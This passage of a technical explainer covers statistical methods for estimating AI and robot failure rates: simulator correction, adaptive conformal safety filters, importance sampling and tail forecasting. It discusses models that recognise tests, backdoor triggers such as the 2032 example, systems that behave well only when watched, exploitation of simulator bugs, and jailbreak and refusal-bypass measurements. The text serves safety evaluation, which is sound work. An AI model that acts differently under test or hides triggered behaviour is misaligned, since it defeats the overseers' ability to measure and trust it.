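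$$\hat\mu = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j) + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big).$$

The second average, the rectifier, measures the simulator's error on the paired trials. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 60 paired situations, it succeeds 52 times in the simulator and 44 times in reality, and every situation where it succeeds in reality is one where it also succeeds in the simulator. The simulator overstates success in these pairs by 8 in 60, or 13.3 percentage points. Subtracting this from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 76.7%.

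The real trials alone give a success rate of 73.3%. The corrected estimate is higher because the simulated success rate was only 86.7% in the 60 situations, which suggests they were harder than average. The correction also lowers the standard error from 5.7 to 4.4 points. If the simulated and real outcomes were unrelated, the correction would raise the standard error to 7.2 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

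Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used this method to test a robot arm that picks up objects. They compared their 90% intervals, based on 60 paired trials, with intervals from real trials alone:

| Policy tested | Correlation between simulated and real scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.72 | over 25% |
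| Trained on seven objects, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Same policy without the hardest starting position | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows test the same policy. The simulator was better at predicting that one position was hard than at predicting the smaller differences among the easier ones. In the second test, the interval had nearly stopped shrinking after 500 extra simulated runs, and even 50,000 could not narrow it past the limit set by the 60 pairs.

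Paired trials aren't always possible, for example when the real data come from an earlier version of the policy. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on such data to predict real results, and uses its predictions in place of $f$. This reduced the variance of estimates for driving and robot tasks by up to 38.4%, and the largest reduction would otherwise take about 60% more real tests. The network can be badly wrong without biasing the estimate, because its average error appears in both terms and cancels. This holds only if the network didn't learn from the real tests in the rectifier and both sets of situations come from the conditions of real use.

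Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of real trials needed by more than adding simulations does. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a method that scores partial progress and cuts real trials by about 45%. In one comparison, the method needed 18 trials to establish a difference that would take 80 trials if they were scored only as success or failure.

The correction also works for a candidate that exploits a simulator bug. If the candidate always succeeds in the simulator and never in reality, the rectifier is −100 percentage points and the estimated real success rate is zero. But the tester still has to commit to the candidate before the real trials.

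For the 1% limit in the running case, simulation no longer reduces the number of real trials needed. A candidate that never fails in the simulator but fails 1% of the time in reality has a 55% chance of completing 60 real trials without a failure. No number of simulated runs can distinguish it from a safe candidate. Ruling it out with 95% confidence takes 299 real trials without a failure.

### Staged use and monitoring

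Every real use of a candidate is another trial, so an operator can start with a few supervised uses and allow more as evidence builds up. The betting test works well here because it remains valid however often the operator checks the results. The cautious bet described earlier reaches the approval threshold after 332 uses without a failure. However, staged use reveals a bad candidate only when it fails. A candidate with a real failure rate of 1% has a 96% chance of failing at least once in 332 uses, so staged use suits tasks where a supervisor can catch or undo failures.

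An operator who always follows the approved policy never learns how other actions would have turned out. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) studies operators who sometimes depart from a policy computed in a simulator while keeping the expected loss within a limit. The simulator calculates that loss in advance, so an inaccurate simulator also makes the limit on real losses unreliable. The operator's choices depend on earlier results, so a plain average of the outcomes can be biased. Weighting each outcome according to the probability of the choice that led to it removes the bias. In the paper's simulated stocking problem, extra data brought little benefit when mistakes caused only small losses.

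Monitoring has to continue after the last stage, because no finite test can bound the behavior of a policy that acts differently once testing ends. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Monitoring can also adjust a safety margin as errors appear. Ordinary conformal prediction doesn't guarantee coverage here, because each position of a moving robot depends on the one before, and the data are not exchangeable. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, replaces exchangeability with feedback. At each step $t$ it builds an interval from past errors, using a miss rate $\alpha_t$ in place of the target $\alpha$. It then observes the outcome, sets $\text{err}_t$ to 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't,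 and updates

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With a target of 20% and a step size $\lambda$ of 0.05, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 4 points, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 1 point. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\lambda T}.$$

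The numerator stays small because $\alpha_t$ can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the interval includes every outcome, so the next step is a hit and $\alpha_t$ rises. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty, so the next step is a miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. The average miss rate therefore approaches the target, and with these settings it is within 1.7 percentage points of 20% after 1,000 steps.

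This argument makes no assumption about where the data come from, so it holds even if an optimizer influences every outcome. This also makes the guarantee weak. A rule that ignores the data and repeatedly gives four intervals containing every possible outcome, then one empty interval, also misses exactly 20% of the time.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the method to safety filters. A safety filter computes a learned safety score for each action that a task policy proposes, and switches to a backup policy when the score is below a threshold. The paper's version, ACoFi, recomputes the score after each step and records how much too high the earlier score was. Adaptive conformal inference turns these records into a margin that ACoFi adds to the threshold. In the long run, the task policy's actions push the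 safety score below the chosen level on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft safety guarantee.

They tested it on a simulated car that drives to goals around obstacles, in runs of 1,000 steps:

| Filter | Unsafe steps per run | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, target miss rate 50% | 54 | 1.0 |
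| ACoFi, target miss rate 10% | 20 | 0.8 |

ACoFi had clearly fewer unsafe steps than the fixed threshold, though both filters lost most of the task performance. A step counted as unsafe when the learned safety score was too low, so the table doesn't show how many collisions there were.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. ACoFi measures error by comparing the safety score with a later version of itself, and both came from the same wrong model of the car. The recorded error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, so the margin didn't grow, and the car crashed.

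Their own filter compares the state the model predicted with the state it infers from the next camera image. Adaptive conformal inference turns these errors into a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the worst safety score within that radius. In 480 runs with a real robot arm that tips a tomato into a bin, it prevented twice as many failures as the strongest competing filter when the camera images arrived late.

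Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method gives no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real arm, there is a 75% probability that this happens on at most 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks over time. The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may fail once the filter starts to intervene.

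### Acts that nobody can undo

A long-run average guarantee gives little assurance about any particular step. Suppose a drone makes 1,000 decisions, ten of which release a load that it can't retrieve. A 20% target miss rate allows about 200 misses, so the intervals could miss on all ten releases without breaking the guarantee. If an optimizer decides when to release, it will tend to pick moments when the safety score is high, including some when the score is most overstated.

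The update rule also lowers $\alpha_t$ by the same amount after a near-miss as after a catastrophe. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) calls this "severity-blindness" and replaces $\text{err}_t$ with $\text{err}_t\,(1+\beta c_t)$, where $c_t$ is the cost of any safety violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets the sensitivity. With a target of 10%, a step size of 0.05 and $\beta = 10$, a harmless miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 4.5 points and a miss with the worst possible violation lowers it by 54.5. The larger drop immediately makes the filter extremely cautious. The method limits the average cost of violations as well as their frequency.

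The larger correction still comes after the violation, so it protects only later steps. Before an irreversible act, the margin is based on errors from earlier steps. Those errors are a good guide only if the model is about as accurate for the irreversible act as it was for the earlier steps.

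## Rare failures that testing leaves behind

Testing removes failures roughly in order of how often they happen. Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers fails in 1% of its runs. If a single bug causes all the failures, a 300-run test exposes it with 95% probability, and fixing it brings the failure rate to zero. If a thousand separate bugs each cause one failure in 100,000 runs, the test is just as likely to show a failure, but it exposes only about three of the bugs. Fixing those three lowers the failure rate from 1% to 0.997%.

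After many rounds of testing and repair, most of the remaining failures are too rare for the tests to show. The same is true after a search that keeps only candidates with clean records. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Measuring a rare rate takes even more runs than excluding it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that estimating a rate of one in a billion with a relative standard error of 10% takes about $10^{11}$ ordinary runs, because it requires about a hundred failures.

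An agent that runs a million times a day and deletes a database once in a million runs will delete one a day on average.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure rate by testing a different system that fails more often. Suppose the server agent deletes a database in one run in a million, always by mistaking live data for an old backup. The tester can proceed as follows:

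1. Make an altered version of the agent that makes this mistake in half of its runs.
2. Run the altered version 1,000 times.
3. Give each failure a weight, the likelihood ratio between the original agent and the altered one. Here the weight is $0.000001/0.5$, or two millionths.
4. Add up the weights and divide by 1,000.

About 500 runs fail, so the estimate comes out near one in a million, with a standard error of about 3% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need a billion runs for the same precision. In general, if $p(y)$ is the probability that the original system produces run $y$, $q(y)$ the probability that the altered one does, and $\Phi(y)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $N$ runs of the altered system is

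$$\hat\mu = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\Phi(y_i).$$

The estimate's average equals the true failure rate, provided that the altered system can produce every failing run that the original can. The best altered system would always fail and would make every failing run more likely by the same factor, but building it would require already knowing the failure rate.

### A missed way of failing

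Suppose the agent also deletes databases by running an obsolete clean-up script in nine of every million runs, which brings its true failure rate to ten in a million. The tester doesn't know about the script. The altered version, which the tester built to confuse backups with live data, runs the script in only one of every million runs.

In 99.9% of batches of 1,000 runs, the script never appears. The estimate is about one in a million, a tenth of the true rate, and the calculated standard error is still 3%. In the remaining 0.1% of batches, a run with the script appears and has a weight of 9, so the estimate jumps to 0.9%, which is 900 times too high. The average over all batches is correct, but the estimate from nearly every batch is far too low.

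The common check for a few large weights dominating the estimate finds nothing here, because every failure in a typical batch has the same weight. Yang and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which the altered system concentrated on one side of the failure region. Most batches missed the other side and severely underestimated how uneven the coverage was. Drawing a tenth of the runs from the original agent would cap every weight at 10 and prevent the huge jumps, but 1,000 runs would still almost always miss the script.

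Clean runs of the altered system can rule out a rare failure only if the tester has a guarantee that covers all possible failures. If the alteration provably made every failure at least 1,000 times as likely, about 3,000 clean runs would rule out a failure rate of one in a million in the original system. Such a guarantee usually requires knowing where the failures are.

### Finding failures and measuring their rate

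Finding a "jailbreak" prompt that makes a language model give dangerous instructions proves that the model can fail, but not how often users will run into the failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and can miss failures that matter because it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck.

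In adversarial training, a team looks for inputs that cause failures and developers train the system on them. According to *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, failures can survive this process because users try inputs the team never considered, attackers put in more effort than the team did, or a capable system behaves well when it suspects a test. The Center suggests treating the team as a random process that produces inputs and estimating the chance that it would find a failure, even if it never has.

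### Random inputs to small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often rare failures occur. They ran language models with one, two or four layers on random inputs from simple distributions. A "failure" meant that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) was one particular token, such as "tree". The true rates lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would find even the most common of these failures less than once on average.

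Two of the methods used importance sampling, guided by the model's gradients towards input tokens that made the target output more likely. Two others modelled the activations inside the network. The better of these split the activations from each input into two parts and assumed the parts were independent, so it could combine every first part with every second part and cover far more cases than it had sampled. It performed better than plain sampling but worse than both importance-sampling methods.

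Importance sampling still needs examples of failure. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates in newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and recognise the test. An even harder case is a model that fails only on inputs that a cryptographic hash function turns into a long string of zeros. Computing a hash is easy, but finding an input with a given hash is extremely hard, so a search may never find a failure for importance sampling to make more common.

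Methods that use the model's internals might avoid this problem. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-40}$, which the tester can calculate without ever seeing one. But if the features always occur together, the probability is 1%. At the time, the Center's methods of this kind had not outperformed importance sampling.

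### Random answers to a fixed prompt

A language model can also fail on a given prompt by chance, because it draws its answers at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They compared one answer per request, made of the model's most probable tokens, with 10,000 random answers.

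| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Measuring the rates took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling when the samples came from models altered by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. The vector came from comparing the activations on harmful and harmless examples, and it made refusals less likely. The altered model could also write only the first few tokens of an answer and leave the rest to the original model, which keeps the importance weights from varying too much. The method could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples, while 500 answers from the original model would contain no failures 95% of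 the time.

Small changes in wording had large effects. Another language model rewrote each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate of harmful answers rose from $5\times10^{-12}$ to 0.15%. The lower figure is not very reliable. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers and left out requests for which none of those was harmful, so the comparison doesn't cover the lowest rates. A very low estimate could also mean that the steered model missed the original model's usual way of failing. The method also requires access to the model's internals and relies on a second model, which can make mistakes, to judge which answers are harmful.

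Yang and colleagues tested much lower rates by choosing events whose true probabilities they could calculate, such as a particular token appearing in the next 50 tokens. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often and penalises the copy for departing from the original. It doesn't need examples of the event, because it trains on a related signal, such as the probability of the token at each step. After training, they freeze the copy and draw fresh samples from it.

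The table gives the number of runs needed on GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 120 million parameters, for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Event | True rate | Ordinary runs | Runs of the trained copy | Computing cost, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three common words in a set order, within 10 tokens | 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times higher |
| Three words in any order, one of them rarer, within 10 tokens | 3.7 in a million | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 times lower |
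| The same three words in a set order, within 10 tokens | 1.3 in a million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times lower |
| One rare token within 50 tokens (average of ten events) | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | about 950 times lower |

The method is worth using only for rare events, because training the copy takes a fixed amount of work. Events that allow words in any order are harder to handle, because the copy has to cover every possible order. These word events have a good training signal, but a real failure, such as an agent gaining permissions and then deleting data, may have none, or one that points to only some of the ways it can happen.

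Yang and colleagues also explain why the usual error measure, the average squared relative error, can hide dangerous mistakes. An estimate that is far too low has a squared relative error of at most 1, whereas an estimate 100 times too high has one of 9,801. In one of their tests, the event with the worst underestimates showed the greatest improvement over plain sampling by this measure.

### Forecasting from a small test set

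A developer who has tested a thousand prompts may want to know what will happen with a million. For each prompt, Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to it. They rank the prompts and look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. If $Q(n)$ is the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they find that for large $n$

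$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where they fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set. Suppose one prompt in 100 exceeds a probability of $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter for a tenfold increase in prompts, and the formula assumes that it will keep doing so. The forecast is then $10^{-4.5}$ for one prompt in 10,000, about 0.04% for one in 100,000 and 0.3% for one in a million.

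The tests used prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. Real failures can take many forms, so measuring their probability requires repeated sampling.

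The forecast assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that risk grows smoothly. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, which would break the first assumption. A hidden trigger breaks the second assumption. If the model fails only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, the other prompts can all have tiny elicitation probabilities that reveal nothing about the phrase.

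### Testing models through their public interface

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare failures without access to the model's internals. Their method, RareTrap, uses a small second model to turn random numbers into prompts of 40 tokens, which defines an exact distribution of prompts. It also needs a severity score, such as the length of the answer. It then works in levels:

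1. Send 1,000 random prompts and keep the tenth with the most severe answers.
2. Make small random changes to the kept prompts to get a new set of 1,000, all at least as severe as the cut-off.
3. Repeat until at least a tenth of the set counts as failures.
4. Multiply one tenth for each completed level by the share of failures in the last set.

For Qwen3-14B, the failure was an answer that endlessly repeated itself. After three levels, 41% of the final set failed, so the estimate was $0.1^3 \times 0.41$, or 0.041%. The estimate took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of independent prompts would have contained one or two failures. The method also worked on two commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its medium reasoning setting, gave answers of at least 6,000 tokens to about 0.02% of the prompts.

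The estimates depend heavily on how the method creates prompts. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the rate of answers over 20,000 tokens was 55% when the prompts came from the model's own vocabulary and 0.9% when they came from another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as reference measurements for comparing models, not as forecasts of failure in real use. The method also requires failures to have milder versions that can guide the search, which are missing when a model behaves perfectly until a trigger appears.

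### When the estimate becomes the target

All these methods estimate the failure rate of a system that stays fixed while the tester studies it. If developers train a system to lower the estimate, or pick the candidate with the lowest one, they favour candidates whose failures the estimator misses. Suppose developers are choosing between two versions of the server agent. The first confuses backups with live data twice in a million runs and never runs the old script. The second confuses them once in ten million runs but runs the script ten times in a million. If the estimator covers only the confusion, the second version's estimated failure rate is 20 times lower, although it fails about five times as often.

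The optimizer's curse applies even without a systematic blind spot. Suppose an estimator is within a factor of ten of the true risk 95% of the time, and half of the estimates outside that range are too low. Among 100 equally dangerous candidates, there is then a 92% chance that at least one looks more than ten times safer than it is.

Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, since the estimate comes from failing inputs that the search found. The training removes those failures and leaves the ones the search can't reach. Hilton hopes estimates based on a model's internals will let developers select against a trigger without finding an input that sets it off. In the 2032 example, a tester could randomize the details of fake articles, such as the president's name, and look for a small chance that some combination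 would convince the model.

The Alignment Research Center makes a similar argument about a system that deliberately behaves well during tests. Such a system will occasionally mistake a test for real use, so it should fail tests slightly more often than a harmless system, and a good estimator could detect the difference. But selecting for a low estimate also favours systems that make this mistake less often, so the difference may shrink as selection continues.

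The Center's proposal also needs a detector that recognises catastrophic actions. An online comment on the proposal, *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?*, raises the concern that optimization could exploit errors in the detector as well as in the estimator. If the detector doesn't recognise the harm a candidate causes, even a perfect estimator will give that candidate a failure rate of zero.

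Fresh samples solve only part of this problem. If the verifier freezes the altered version and draws new runs from it to test a committed candidate, the candidate can't benefit from lucky draws. But a new batch of 1,000 runs would miss the clean-up script again, because the altered version still has the same blind spot.

A withheld estimator can cover some of the blind spots. The verifier builds a second altered version with a different method, never shows its results to the proposer, and uses it once, on the committed candidate. The verifier can also withhold a second detector. Withholding matters for the repair loop that Eshra and colleagues propose, in which developers train a model on the failing prompts and then estimate the same event again. A lower estimate shows progress on that distribution of prompts, and a withheld distribution would show whether the repair also works on other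 prompts.

The withheld estimator may share the first one's weaknesses. Two methods that both need to find a failing input will miss a model that fails only on a particular hash. Repeated submissions are also harder to control than in the earlier tests. An error budget works because the verifier knows the chance that a bad candidate passes each test, but nobody knows the chance that a withheld estimator misses a candidate's main way of failing. If that chance were 30% and the misses were independent, a proposer with five different bad candidates would have an 83% chance of getting at least one past the estimator.

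Ordinary fresh runs of the committed candidate don't have this problem, because the upper limit they give on the failure rate holds wherever the failures are. A verifier can use importance sampling to reject candidates with less computation, and ordinary runs to set the limit it relies on. After 300,000 ordinary runs without a failure, that limit is one in 100,000, however low the importance-sampling estimate is.
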